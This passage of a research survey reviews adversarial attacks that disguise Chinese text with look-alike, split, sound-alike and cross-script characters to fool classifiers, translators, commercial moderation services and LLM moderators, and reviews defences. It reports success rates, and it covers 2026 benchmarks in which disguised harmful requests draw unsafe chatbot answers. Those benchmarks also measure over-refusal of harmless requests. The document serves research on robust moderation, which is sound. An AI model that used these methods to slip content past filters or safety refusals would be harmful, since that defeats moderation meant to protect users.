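Each version's score is 1 − *P* − *ρ*/2, where *P* is the classifier's confidence in the correct label and *ρ* is the share of the 40 versions, counting itself, that differ from this one by at most three words. A version with *P* at 0.30 and 10 of the 40 versions this close scores 0.70 − 0.125 = 0.575. A version with *P* at 0.35 and only 2 this close scores 0.65 − 0.025 = 0.625 and ranks higher. The penalty for similarity stops the search from settling too early on one combination of words. It has no effect on the ranking of the first 40 versions, which have one replaced word each, because any two of them differ by at most two words and so all receive the same penalty.

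The program makes five copies of each of the 20 best versions, most with one further replacement, and keeps the best copy. In the other 20 versions, it copies each word from the best version found so far with a probability of one half. The search ends when the label changes or after 30 rounds. The design imitates an immune system, and Wang and colleagues call the word-copying step "vaccination".

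ISSC was tested on 500 texts from each of five collections, covering news, reviews and logical inference between sentences. The targets were a CNN, an LSTM and four pretrained models. The table shows averages over 24 combinations of collection and model, and the average number of queries per text.

| Attack | Replacements | Success rate | Characters altered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Words predicted by BERT | 69.1% | 19.2% | 76 |
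| Genetic algorithm | Words with similar embeddings | 74.6% | 21.8% | 3,371 |
| Particle swarm | Synonyms | 89.9% | 27.0% | 2,931 |
| Argot | Five kinds | 94.7% | 14.9% | 221 |
| *Expanding Scope* | Four kinds | 95.0% | 17.9% | 164 |
| ISSC | Similar sound-shape codes | 97.3% | 12.3% | 3,707 |

ISSC ranked first on both success and alterations, although Argot altered fewer characters on the inference task. ISSC also needed almost 17 times as many queries as Argot, so it would be much harder to use against a service that limits queries.

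Pretraining again affected the number of alterations more than the success rate. On ChnSentiCorp, a collection of reviews, ISSC succeeded on 99.8% of texts against the CNN and 96.2% against BERT, but altered 6.7% of characters for the CNN and 13.4% for BERT. On the same collection, Wang and colleagues' own version of Argot succeeded on 90.4% of texts against BERT and altered 19.4% of characters, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 81.5% and 37%. The texts and the implementation of the attack differed, so neither pair of figures measures a fixed property of BERT.

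When ISSC kept its sound-shape replacements but ranked the words only once, by deletion, its success rate against BERT on ChnSentiCorp fell from 96.2% to 88.3%, and the share of altered characters rose from 13.4% to 23.2%. Both results are slightly worse than Argot's, so ISSC's advantage over Argot seems to come from its search, though its replacements may still be easier to read.

To test whether the altered texts also fool a large language model, the researchers gave GPT-4, through the ChatGPT website, 100 news texts that had deceived BERT. ISSC's texts succeeded 20% of the time, Argot's 17% and those from *Expanding Scope* 16%. The researchers excluded some successes in which the meaning had clearly changed. Differences of three or four texts in 100 could easily be due to chance. The researchers give no accuracy for GPT-4 on the original texts, so some of its errors may be unrelated to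 the alterations.

### Look-alikes in machine translation

A translation program has to account for every character, so a change that leaves the topic of a text intact can still ruin its translation. Xue, Hao and colleagues (2024) use 未 and 末 as their main example in *Vision-fused Attack*. In the sentence about the park, a translator given 周未 instead of 周末 ("weekend") may read 周 as a name and 未 as "not yet", and so leave out the weekend. Xue and colleagues argue that earlier attacks on translators had considered only meaning, although people see a text before they understand it.

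The method first translates the English reference translation back into Chinese, which gives a second wording of the source sentence and so more words to alter. A language model then ranks the words by importance. For each character, the program collects one set of candidates that share a component with it and another set that look similar as images. To build the second set, it finds the characters whose images have the highest cosine similarity to the original, then ranks them again by mean squared error, the average squared difference between pixels. It replaces at most one character in any word and at most 20% of characters overall.

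The last step checks how much the whole altered sentence looks like the original. The program renders both sentences as images and compares them with LPIPS, a measure based on the features that an image-recognition network extracts. It then adds a weighted sum of the scores for the individual characters to the sentence's score, and rejects the altered sentence if the total is below 0.95.

Comparing images of the original and altered sentences favours substitution over splitting. Replacing 末 with 未 leaves every other character in place, while splitting 树 into 木又寸 pushes everything after it two squares to the right, so the two images no longer line up. A whole sentence can also score well despite a poor replacement, because most of the characters in the two images are identical.

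Xue and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 1 by the word sequences it shares with a human translation. They counted an attack as successful if it more than halved the BLEU score. The table shows results for translating Chinese news from a 2019 translation contest into English. The large language models translated texts that the attack had generated for the standard translator.

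| System | BLEU, original | BLEU, altered | Success rate | Best rival attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard translator (Marian) | 0.178 | 0.107 | 38.2% | 23.4% |
| Translator that reads pixels | 0.069 | 0.053 | 23.2% | 21.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.156 | 0.099 | 38.5% | 30.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.226 | 0.168 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| Baichuan-13B | 0.227 | 0.176 | 21.1% | 19.9% |
| ERNIE | 0.275 | 0.205 | 22.3% | 21.3% |

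Look-alikes beat the other attacks by a large margin only against the standard translator and, to a lesser extent, LLaMA. The margin was about one percentage point against Baichuan and ERNIE, which were trained on much more Chinese text. Xue and colleagues suggest that these models had acquired something like human perception of characters. A simpler explanation is that a model that knows Chinese better can infer the intended word from context, whatever the wrong character looks like.

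The test on the translator that reads pixels is one of the few direct tests of Chinese look-alikes on such a model. The look-alike attack's advantage over rival attacks fell from 14.8 points to 1.6, as expected if similar characters gave the model similar input. But the model translated even the original news texts very poorly, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Candidates from the picture search damaged translations more than those that share a component, with success rates of 47.6% and 28.3% when each type was used alone. The altered sentences were almost equally close to the originals on SSIM, a measure that compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small areas of two images (0.944 and 0.955). Removing the check on visual closeness raised the success rate of the full method from 38.2% to 54.2%.

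### Testing moderation services

Liu and colleagues also found that some of Argot's texts got past a commercial moderation service that the program had never queried. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested such services systematically in *MTTM*, using metamorphic testing, a software engineering method for cases where nobody can list the correct output for every input. The tester instead checks a relation between two outputs. Here, if a service flags a text as toxic, it should also flag an altered version that means the same.

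Three annotators examined 2,000 English and Chinese messages to find realistic alterations. They judged 1,476 to be toxic, and 121 of those to contain deliberate alterations. Sound-alikes appeared in 36.4% of the 121, look-alikes in 12.3% and splits in 5.0% (about six messages).

For Chinese, the program alters the 20 words most typical of each toxic collection compared with general text. It takes look-alikes with a similarity above 0.7 from SimilarCharacter, the open dataset that Xiong and colleagues also used. It takes splits from the chaizi dictionary, which Argot also used. Unlike Argot or ISSC, it does not use the service's responses and submits each altered text only once.

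Wang and colleagues began with texts that two Chinese commercial services flagged. The table gives the share of altered versions that the services then failed to flag.

| Type of text | Alteration | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Look-alike | 28.0% | 75.9% |
| Abuse | Splitting | 16.3% | 52.7% |
| Abuse | Sound-alike | 26.8% | 77.4% |
| Spam | Look-alike | 51.0% | 75.7% |
| Spam | Splitting | 49.3% | 81.3% |
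| Spam | Sound-alike | 48.9% | 75.7% |
| Pornography | Look-alike | 35.2% | 47.2% |
| Pornography | Splitting | 19.7% | 31.0% |
| Pornography | Sound-alike | 36.6% | 47.2% |

These rates apply only to texts that the services caught in their original form. Service A had flagged 985 of 1,515 abusive texts and Service B had flagged 598, while each caught less than 30% of the spam. The share of all toxic texts that got through was therefore higher than the rates in the table.

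For abuse and pornography, splitting characters defeated the services less often than replacing them with look-alikes did. One reason may be that many characters can't be split, so the program probably altered less of each text. Inserting a special symbol into a word defeated the services in at most 2.2% of cases, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the services remove unusual symbols before classifying a text. A filter can't just delete look-alikes and split characters, because they are ordinary Chinese characters.

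### Look-alikes compared with sound-alikes

Studies that tested look-alikes and sound-alikes separately differ on which is more effective. In the Argot experiments on a CNN, look-alikes alone succeeded more often than sound-alikes. *Expanding Scope* (Liu, Cai and Qi, 2023) found the opposite for BERT and RoBERTa. It compared look-alikes, sound-alikes, synonyms from a dictionary of meanings and words predicted by a language model, and look-alikes had the lowest success rate on both sentiment classification and logical inference. For the two commercial services in MTTM, the results for look-alikes and sound-alikes never differed by more than about two percentage points.

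The studies chose look-alikes differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. Argot searches for the character closest in shape, while *Expanding Scope* picks at random from characters that share a component with the original. *Expanding Scope* also rejects a replacement if a separate model rates the altered text below 0.9 for similarity in meaning. That rule cut the success of sound-alikes and synonyms most sharply, so it can't be why look-alikes came last.

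An ordinary character-based model has no information about shape or sound, so neither kind of resemblance should be more harmful in itself. The two kinds differ in how many candidates they offer and how those candidates are distributed among the embeddings. An attack that can try many candidates is more likely to find a damaging one, and combining several kinds of replacement provides more candidates. With all four kinds, *Expanding Scope* reached a success rate of 96% on classification and 98.2% on inference.

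Look-alike and sound-alike substitutions overlap. The journal version of Argot lists replacing 很 ("very") with 狠 ("ruthless") as a look-alike substitution, but both characters are pronounced *hěn*.

*RoChBert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) builds a graph of 7,707 characters, with 81,108 links for similar shape and 32,894 for similar sound. The graph has only 109,706 links in total, which implies that about 4,300 pairs are similar in both ways. That is roughly 5% of the look-alike pairs, whereas most of the shape errors in pupils' spelling also involved sound. People who choose replacements by hand, like pupils who make mistakes, probably favour pairs that are similar in both shape and sound.

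### Training on altered text

If pretraining on ordinary text does not protect a model, developers can fine-tune it on altered text. Wang and colleagues did this in the MTTM study with an English BERT model for detecting abuse. They took 300 altered texts that had fooled the model and added them to its training data. Its error rate fell from 71.3% to 0% on look-alike letters and from 49.5% to 1.4% on split letters, such as VV for W. Accuracy on unaltered text fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%.

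The result may not carry over to Chinese. A letter has a few look-alikes, while StoneSkipping's graph gives a Chinese character hundreds of variants on average, so 300 training examples would cover a far smaller share of the possible variants. The test also used the same method to generate altered texts before and after retraining.

In the 2024 study of ISSC, Wang and colleagues retrained a Chinese BERT model on product reviews with 500 altered texts, about a tenth of the number in the original training data. When they attacked the model again, ISSC's success rate was 61.4%, down from 97.1%, which still left the model far from safe. ISSC can query a model thousands of times to find a weakness that remains after retraining, whereas MTTM submits each text only once.

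RoChBert combines retraining with information about similar characters, much as StoneSkipping did for older classifiers. It uses a graph of similar characters to learn an embedding for each character that reflects its look-alikes and sound-alikes, and it joins these embeddings to the output of a pretrained model during fine-tuning. To find look-alikes for the graph, Zhang and colleagues compared both images and stroke codes. A network that compared images rated 微 as close to 徵, which has the same left-middle-right layout, but rated 微 and 薇, a pair that spammers use, as dissimilar. The grass component on top of 薇 shifts the rest of the character. Stroke codes help with this pair because the strokes of 微 appear as an unbroken run within 薇.

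RoChBert trains on both the final text of a successful attack and the intermediate texts, so each attack yields several training examples instead of one. The intermediate texts have lowered the model's confidence but not yet changed its label.

Zhang and colleagues tested their defence, RoChBert, with three attacks on BERT-based models. Two of the attacks alter important words, and the third alters words chosen at random. RoChBert lowered the success rate by 59.43% for unlimited attacks and by 39.33% for limited ones. All three attacks replace characters with look-alikes or sound-alikes, so the results don't show how well the defence works against look-alikes alone.

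They report that this did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text. This is true of classifying reviews and news, where accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. On logical inference, however, the accuracy of the basic BERT model fell from 71.6% to 67.8% and 67.3% with training texts from the two attacks that target important words, and to 70.3% with texts from the random attack. Inference depends on small differences in wording between two sentences, so a model that learns to treat similar characters as interchangeable may lose information it needs.

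## Large language models as moderators, 2025 to 2026

Developers can use a large language model as a moderator without training it on labelled texts, by describing abuse in words and asking whether a text contains any. The training data for these models also contains far more Chinese than BERT's, including posts with altered characters, so they might cope better with such text. Two benchmarks, CNTP (2025) and SinoGlyphBench (September 2026), test this in detail.

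### Nine models and eight alterations

Yang and colleagues built the CNTP test set around their list of eight alterations. They started with 2,533 toxic and 2,696 harmless sentences from an existing collection of Chinese online text. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked out the toxic words in each toxic sentence, and annotators judged 98.6% of its selections correct. Yang and colleagues then applied each alteration to those words only and discarded versions that were hard to read, which left 20,087 altered sentences, about 2,500 for each alteration.

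Nine models labelled every sentence 1 (toxic) or 0 (not toxic). Yang and colleagues instructed them, in both Chinese and English, to answer 0 if a sentence was unclear and contained no insult. A model that followed this instruction would therefore give a 0 to a sentence it could not read.

The table shows detection rates in percent for five of the models and the average for all nine. o3-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers.

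| Model | Chinese prompt: unaltered | Look-alike | Split | English prompt: unaltered | Look-alike | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 91.8 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 90.3 | 63.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 66.5 | 74.2 | 77.3 | 38.0 | 39.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.5 | 61.8 | 59.0 | 86.0 | 50.1 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.1 | 59.6 | 56.0 | 70.9 | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-turbo | 90.6 | 85.9 | 83.0 | 89.9 | 67.4 | 59.4 |
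| Average of all nine | 86.2 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 55.9 | 54.5 |

With the Chinese prompt, look-alikes and splitting each lowered the average detection rate by 17 percentage points. Sound-alikes lowered it by 35 points, to 51.3%, while traditional characters hardly affected it. In MTTM, by contrast, the two commercial services had missed look-alikes and sound-alikes at nearly the same rate. Yang and colleagues often made look-alikes by adding or removing a component, which leaves most of the character intact, whereas a sound-alike may look nothing like the original.

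The language of the prompt mattered most for altered text. Switching the instruction from Chinese to English lowered GPT-4o's detection rate by 4 points on unaltered sentences, 29 on look-alikes and 34 on split characters. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model detects toxic text better when the prompt is in the same language as the text. In one example, look-alikes disguised a mocking term for an overconfident man, and GPT-4o interpreted the sentence as praise for his eloquence.

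Detection also depended on the wording of the instruction. Yang and colleagues compared three versions in each language on three models. With a shorter Chinese version, Qwen-turbo's detection of look-alikes fell from 85.9% to 46.9%. With a longer Chinese version that included examples, GPT-4o-mini's fell from 61.8% to 34.9%. Both drops are larger than those the look-alikes had caused. Yang and colleagues take the comparison as support for their original wording, which usually gave the highest detection rates. But they report no results for unaltered or harmless sentences in this test, so the other wordings may have made the models less likely to flag any sentence.

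A model that flags almost everything will have a high detection rate, so that rate has to be read alongside the false alarm rate. Yang and colleagues report F1 scores for toxic and harmless text together, but these are hard to reconcile with their other figures. GPT-4o-mini detected 85.5% of the unaltered toxic sentences and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the harmless ones, which implies an F1 score of about 0.91. At its average detection rate for altered text, the score would be about 0.79, but the paper gives 0.60. The highest score for any model is 0.65, the same as a program would get by flagging every sentence in the original set. Yang and colleagues report false alarm rates for only two of the nine models, so Qwen-turbo's lead in the table may reflect a lower threshold for flagging instead of better recognition of toxic text.

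### Flagging altered text without reading it

Yang and colleagues then tried to improve the models by giving them ten examples of each alteration in the prompt, with labels and short explanations. Separately, they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10, 20 or 40 examples. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's results on split text for both methods and for a third, in which the model works in steps.

| Method | Split text detected | Harmless text wrongly flagged | Altered text misinterpreted |
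|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 59.0% | 2.7% | not reported |
| Examples in the prompt | 87.1% | 4.0% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 to 40 examples | 97.9% to 99.4% | 30.6% to 32.8% | 74.1% |
| Three-step prompt | 97.3% | 3.2% | 47.8% |

Fine-tuning on ten examples raised detection of split text from 59.0% to 98.1%, but it also raised the share of harmless sentences that the model flagged from 2.7% to 30.6%. With the paper's settings, the ten examples fit in one batch, so three passes would have updated the model's parameters only about three times. Yang and colleagues do not say whether any of the ten were harmless. If none were, the easiest thing for the model to learn was to answer "toxic" more often.

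Yang and colleagues call this overcorrection. They had altered only the toxic sentences, so the false alarms came from unaltered posts. The fine-tuned model had become more likely to flag text in general, not only text with odd characters. One false alarm was a post admiring someone who runs five kilometres a day, in which the writer joked that their own legs would break.

The last column comes from a check of whether the model understood the altered text. The paper does not give the number of texts checked, but most of the percentages match counts out of about 30, so they are rough. In one case, GPT-4o-mini misread 犭侯, the pieces of 猴 ("monkey"), as 狗 ("dog") and the pieces of 歧视 ("discriminate") as an insult, but it still correctly flagged the sentence as toxic.

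A model can often label a text correctly without working out which characters the pieces form, by treating nonsensical strings as a sign that the writer is hiding something. This would explain why examples in the prompt raised detection so much while models still misinterpreted most of the altered texts. The false alarm rate would not show whether a model does this, because the harmless sentences had not been altered.

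False alarms matter more when abuse is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are abusive, all with their key characters split. At the rates above, the original GPT-4o-mini would catch 59 of them and wrongly flag 268 harmless messages. The version fine-tuned on ten examples would catch 98 and wrongly flag 3,028.

The three-step prompt has the model first assess whether a sentence might be toxic, then restore any altered characters, then choose a label. It detected almost as much split text as fine-tuning did, with about a tenth of the false alarms, so better detection did not require flagging text more readily in general. The model still misinterpreted almost half of the split texts that Yang and colleagues checked. The order of the steps may encourage the model to guess, because it assesses toxicity before it restores the characters. Yang and colleagues tested this prompt only on GPT-4o-mini,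 and only on splitting, pinyin initials and emoji, all of which the prompt describes.

### Altering the words that matter

SinoGlyphBench, by Wang and colleagues, alters harmless texts as well as harmful ones, which is necessary to find out whether models treat odd characters as suspicious in themselves. It takes 980 items from three collections, including CNTP, and gives each item one of four labels. "Hostile" texts attack a social group, "abusive" texts attack in other ways, "benign" texts are harmless, and "context-dependent" texts are too unclear to judge. The first two labels count as harmful.

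The benchmark covers two alterations: splitting and cross-script substitution, such as カロ for 加. It does not cover replacing one Chinese character with another, such as 未 for 末. Annotators marked the words in each item that determine its label, which Wang and colleagues call semantic anchors. In the mildly insulting sentence 你唱歌真难听 ("your singing is really awful"), the anchor would be 难听 ("awful to listen to"). Each item then appears in an original and three altered versions:

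| Part altered | Example with splitting |
|---|---|
| None | 你唱歌真难听 |
| Anchors only | 你唱歌真又隹口斤 |
| Background only | 亻尔口昌哥欠真难听 |
| Both | 亻尔口昌哥欠真又隹口斤 |

The anchor and the background often differ in how many characters can be altered. In this example, there are two in the anchor and three in the background. To make the comparison fairer, Wang and colleagues also selected a strict subset of 157 items in which the two counts are equal.

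The study tested 12 models, two each from the GPT, DeepSeek, Intern, Qwen, Gemini and Claude families. All are newer than the models in the CNTP study, and they include GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of the 176,916 paired evaluations compared one model's labels for the original and altered versions of an item, with the same prompt and form of input. Conditioned accuracy was 75.7%, meaning the models kept about three quarters of the correct labels they had given to the originals. The share of harmful texts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other texts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7.

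| Part altered | Loss of accuracy | Conditioned accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors only | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Background only | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

Altering the anchors reduced accuracy more than altering the background, even though the number of altered characters was about the same. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for the share of characters altered, the accuracy gap shrank only from 2.0 to 1.8 points. Altering both reduced accuracy by more than the two separate losses combined. This would make sense if the models use intact words to work out altered ones, since a text altered throughout has few intact words left.

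False alarms, by contrast, rose by similar amounts when only the anchors were altered (5.1 points) and when only the background was (4.8 points). In the background-only version, the words that make a text harmless are still fully legible, yet the models flagged it as harmful more often. This supports the idea that models react to odd characters in themselves. But if that were their only reaction, they would have missed fewer harmful texts, and they missed more.

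### Text, images and warnings

Wang and colleagues also gave the altered texts to ten of the models as images, in black type on a white background. The two DeepSeek models did not take part because they accept only text. On the strict subset, with a prompt that did not mention deliberate disguise, conditioned accuracy was as follows:

| Form of input | Splitting | Cross-script substitution |
|---|---|---|
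| Text | 83.6% | 76.2% |
| Image | 78.1% | 80.7% |

The text averages include the DeepSeek models, but leaving them out changes the figures only to 82.6% and 76.1%.

Images helped models with cross-script substitution but made split characters harder to interpret. In text, カ and ロ are encoded as Japanese syllables, unrelated to the Chinese components they resemble, while an image preserves the resemblance. The pieces of a split character are mostly Chinese characters themselves, and models may have seen such spellings in their training text. When the text is an image, the model has to recognise the pieces as well as combine them. This qualifies the case for adding images to moderation systems. *MMBERT* (2025), which proposes a multimodal classifier for disguised Chinese hate speech, argues that text-only models often miss visual and phonetic cues.

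The averages hide large differences between models. The next table gives conditioned accuracy for texts altered throughout, the hardest version.

| Model | Split, text | Cross-script, text | Split, image | Cross-script, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88.2% | 76.9% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0% | 66.7% | 71.2% | 76.1% |
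| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.3% | 62.8% | 55.9% | 72.8% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 43.3% | 57.6% | 52.5% |
| Average of all models tested | 77.8% | 66.7% | 70.2% | 74.1% |

On these 157 items, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly all of its correct labels when every available character was split, while Intern-S1-Pro lost almost half of its own.

Warning the models that the text might contain deliberate alterations helped only slightly. On the strict subset, it raised conditioned accuracy for text from 83.6% to 84.6% with splitting and from 76.2% to 77.6% with cross-script substitution. For images, the gains were 1.5 and 1.0 points, respectively. One reason may be that the ordinary prompt already had the models transcribe the text and recover the intended message, and included a note that the input might be noisy or in mixed scripts. In the CNTP study, where the original prompt had no such step, adding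 one raised detection far more.

Some models gained more than the average from the warning. It raised GPT-5.5's conditioned accuracy on fully altered cross-script text from 66.7% to 76.8%, and the two Intern models' conditioned accuracy on fully split text from 67.0% to 78.0%. A longer prompt that added examples of split characters reached only 72.4% on the split text. Changing the font of the images had no consistent effect. With one prompt, a serif font improved the Intern models' results for splitting by 7.8 points but worsened those for cross-script substitution by 3.9 points.

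### Reading, recovery and judgment

Each model answer contained a transcription of the visible text, a guess at the writer's intended message, a short interpretation and a label. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers to altered texts by where each first went wrong.

| First error | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Transcription (less than 85% similar to the visible text) | 24.8% |
| Recovery (less than 70% similar to the original message) | 12.0% |
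| Label | 32.8% |
| Invalid answer | 0.1% |
| No error | 30.4% |

Models probably understood the text in some of the cases counted as transcription errors. Suppose a model receives 周末我们去公园种木又寸 and transcribes it as 周末我们去公园种树. It has understood the sentence but replaced three of the 11 visible characters, 木又寸, with one, 树. The transcription is 73% similar to the visible text by edit distance, so it counts as an error.

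Judging by the paper's accuracy figures for each label, the models labelled about 45% of the altered texts correctly. Only 30% of answers passed all three stages, so about a third of the correct labels followed a failed transcription or recovery. With the looser and stricter thresholds Wang and colleagues also tried, this share ranges from 23% to 45%. Some of these cases are harmless normalisations like the one above. Others may resemble the CNTP cases in which GPT-4o-mini misread the sentence but still gave the right label.

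Many of the label errors have little to do with altered characters. The same figures imply that the models labelled only about half of the original texts correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost almost no correct labels when characters were split, agreed with the reference labels on only 67% of the strict subset before any characters were altered.

### How much of the loss comes from the alterations

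The reference labels are uncertain. Before the two annotators discussed their differences, their agreement on the 980 items had a kappa of 0.333, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On a subset of 100 items, kappa was 0.462. Wang and colleagues settled the disagreements with written guidelines, but a model that chooses a different label may agree with one of the annotators. On the original texts, models matched the reference label for 89% of benign texts, 51% of hostile ones, 30% of abusive ones and 6% of context-dependent ones.

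Conditioned accuracy is meant to avoid this problem by counting only texts that a model labelled correctly in their original form. But a model that is undecided between two labels may have picked the right one by luck, and it can lose that label on a second try even if the text is unchanged. The figures suggest that many labels were unstable. About 89,000 of the original labels were correct, and about 21,600 of those became wrong after the alterations. Accuracy fell by only 5 points, or about 8,900 labels, so roughly 12,700 labels must have changed from wrong to right. The alterations are unlikely to have made that many texts easier to judge.

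Running the unaltered texts twice and counting the labels that change would be a direct check, but Wang and colleagues do not report doing this. They set the temperature to 0 where they could, which makes a model choose its most probable output, but a hosted service may still give different answers to the same text.

They apparently ran the original texts separately for each alteration, so their tables contain traces of a repeated run. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the conditioned accuracies for splitting (89.3%, 91.3% and 83.5%) correspond to 92, 94 and 86 out of 103 texts. Those for cross-script substitution (81.7%, 81.7% and 63.3%) correspond to 89, 89 and 69 out of 109. The model therefore seems to have labelled 103 of the 157 original texts correctly in one run and 109 in the other, with the same texts and prompt. The same calculation gives different totals for nine of the 12 models, though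 most of the differences are four texts or fewer.

For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the difference is 3.8 percentage points in accuracy, close to the 5-point loss that the benchmark attributes to the alterations overall. Such differences should largely cancel out across many models and items, so the 5-point figure is probably sound. The 24.3% loss of correct labels is less reliable because fluctuation can only lower conditioned accuracy, so some of that loss would have occurred without any alteration. The comparison between anchors and background is more reliable than that figure because fluctuation affects both in the same way.

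Some of the "original" texts were already disguised. One of the three source collections, from *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025), consists of posts in which people had replaced offensive words with sound-alikes. Items from CNTP may also contain one of its eight alterations. For such texts, the benchmark measures the effect of adding a second disguise. The loss could be smaller than for plain text, because a model that already failed on the original has no correct label to lose, or larger, because two disguises may be harder to read than one. Wang and colleagues do not report results by source, so the direction of the effect is unknown.

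### Disguised requests to chatbots

Other benchmarks from 2026 include shape-based alterations in requests that test whether a chatbot will refuse. A moderator that misreads a harmful post lets it through, but a chatbot that misreads a harmful request will probably give a useless answer. An altered request therefore succeeds only if the model interprets it correctly and still does not refuse.

*CSSBench* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small Chinese models with at most 8 billion parameters on harmful requests from six areas, such as fraud and privacy. About one in three altered requests received an unsafe answer. Compared with the same requests in plain Chinese, the rate of unsafe answers rose by an average of 48% for Qwen3-8B, the model with the best overall score, but fell by 6% or 7% for three models from Tencent's Hunyuan family. Zhou and colleagues explain that the weaker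 models already gave many unsafe answers to plain requests, so there was little room for an increase. That would explain a lack of change, but a fall may also mean that the models did not understand some of the altered requests.

The results do not isolate the effect of changing a character's shape. Zhou and colleagues count Martian script and traditional characters as part of a "homophone" category, and they report their main results by area and type of question, not by type of alteration. They used another model, Qwen3Guard, to judge whether an answer was unsafe. Qwen3Guard received the altered request together with the answer, so it may have had the same difficulty reading the request as the models being tested.

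CSSBench also contains 250 harmless requests on sensitive topics, to detect models that refuse too much. Several models that seemed safe on the harmful requests also refused many of the harmless ones, much as the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini flagged harmless posts.

In *Beyond English and Evasion*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026) published 1,897 Chinese prompts written by a native speaker who knows the slang of Chinese online communities. They have not yet tested any models on the prompts. They mention character splitting as a common disguise, but it is not one of their nine categories. Look-alikes share a category with misspellings and sound-alikes, and only 20 of the 480 prompts about self-harm and violence that they classified fall into it. The correct response to each annotated prompt is to refuse, redirect the user to support, or answer normally. All 501 prompts about drugs and illicit trade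 should be refused, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on that part. The annotated prompts about self-harm and violence are a better test of whether a model is too cautious, because 76 of the 147 are harmless and should be answered normally.

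## Traditional and variant forms

Replacing the simplified character 树 ("tree") with the traditional 樹 changes the character but not the word, so anyone who knows traditional characters reads it directly. A look-alike or a split character puts different words into the sentence, and the reader has to infer the intended one. A program can connect 树 and 樹 only if a developer supplies the connection or the model learns it in training.

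### One word, several forms

The Chinese government introduced simplified characters in the 1950s and 1960s, and its 1986 list contains 2,235 of them. Singapore and Malaysia also adopted them, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau kept the traditional forms. Some simplified characters only shorten a component, as when 語 ("language") became 语. Others have a new outline. 樂 ("happy" or "music") has 15 strokes, and its simplified form, 乐, has five. In other cases the government reused a simpler character that sounded similar. For example, 後 ("after") became 后, which also means "empress".

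Because of such mergers, one simplified character can correspond to several traditional ones:

| Simplified | Traditional | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| 乐 | 樂 | 楽 |
| 国 ("country") | 國 | 国 |
| 发 | 發 ("send out"), 髮 ("hair") | 発, 髪 |
| 后 | 後 ("after"), 后 ("empress") | 後, 后 |
| 干 | 乾 ("dry"), 幹 ("do"), 干 ("concern") | 乾, 幹, 干 |

The Chinese government's 2013 table of standard characters distinguishes 96 such groups. Conversely, a few traditional characters have more than one simplified form. For example, 乾 becomes 干 when it means "dry" but stays 乾 in the name of the Qianlong emperor, 乾隆.

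Japan simplified its characters separately, so its forms sometimes match the mainland Chinese ones and sometimes match neither the simplified nor the traditional Chinese form. A writer who wants to swap 乐 can therefore use the traditional 樂 or the Japanese 楽, though fewer Chinese readers will know the Japanese form. Places that use traditional characters also have different standards. The standard form of "inside" is 裡 in Taiwan and 裏 in Hong Kong.

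### What Unicode merges and what it keeps apart

Unicode gives 乐, 樂 and 楽 the unrelated numbers 4E50, 6A02 and 697D. The traditional form, 樂, also has three duplicates in a block of compatibility characters, because an older South Korean standard listed it once for each of its Korean pronunciations. All three look the same as 樂 on screen.

Unicode normalization is a standard procedure for replacing such duplicates with a single number. Both its strict version, NFC, and its looser one, NFKC, replace the three duplicates of 樂 with 6A02. Unicode also encodes the 214 Kangxi radicals a second time, as symbols for dictionary indexes, and only NFKC converts these to the ordinary characters. Another block holds 115 other radical forms, of which NFKC converts only two.

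| Pair | NFC | NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate of 樂 (F914) and 樂 (6A02) | merges | merges |
| Wood radical (2F4A) and 木 (6728) | keeps apart | merges |
| Radical form of 民, "people" (2EA0), and 民 (6C11) | keeps apart | keeps apart |
| 黃 and 黄 ("yellow") | keeps apart | keeps apart |
| 乐 and 樂 | keeps apart | keeps apart |
| 未 and 末 | keeps apart | keeps apart |

Radical symbols often get into ordinary text by accident, especially when people copy it from PDF files, so they are weak evidence of disguise.

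Normalization keeps 乐 and 樂 separate because they are different spellings, and a reader in Taipei would notice the change. Unihan, the Unicode Consortium's database of Chinese characters, records the connection between them. It has one field for a character's traditional forms and another for its simplified forms. The traditional field for 发 contains 發 and 髮, and the one for 后 contains both 後 and 后 itself. Other fields cover characters that can generally replace each other, those that can do so only in certain contexts, and those that differ only in typeface. A separate field covers unrelated characters that people might confuse by sight. Normalization does not use these data, so a developer has to build them into a program.

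### When training brings the two forms together

Because 乐 and 樂 have different Unicode code points, a character-based model keeps a separate embedding for each. If its training data contains only simplified text, 樂 is either missing from the vocabulary or has an untrained embedding.

If the training text includes both scripts, methods that learn from neighbouring characters can give 乐 and 樂 similar embeddings without any explicit link between them. 乐 often follows 快 in 快乐 ("happy") and 音 in 音乐 ("music"), and 樂 follows the same two characters in 快樂 and 音樂. About three in ten of the 8,105 standard characters have a different traditional form, so most neighbours are the same in both scripts.

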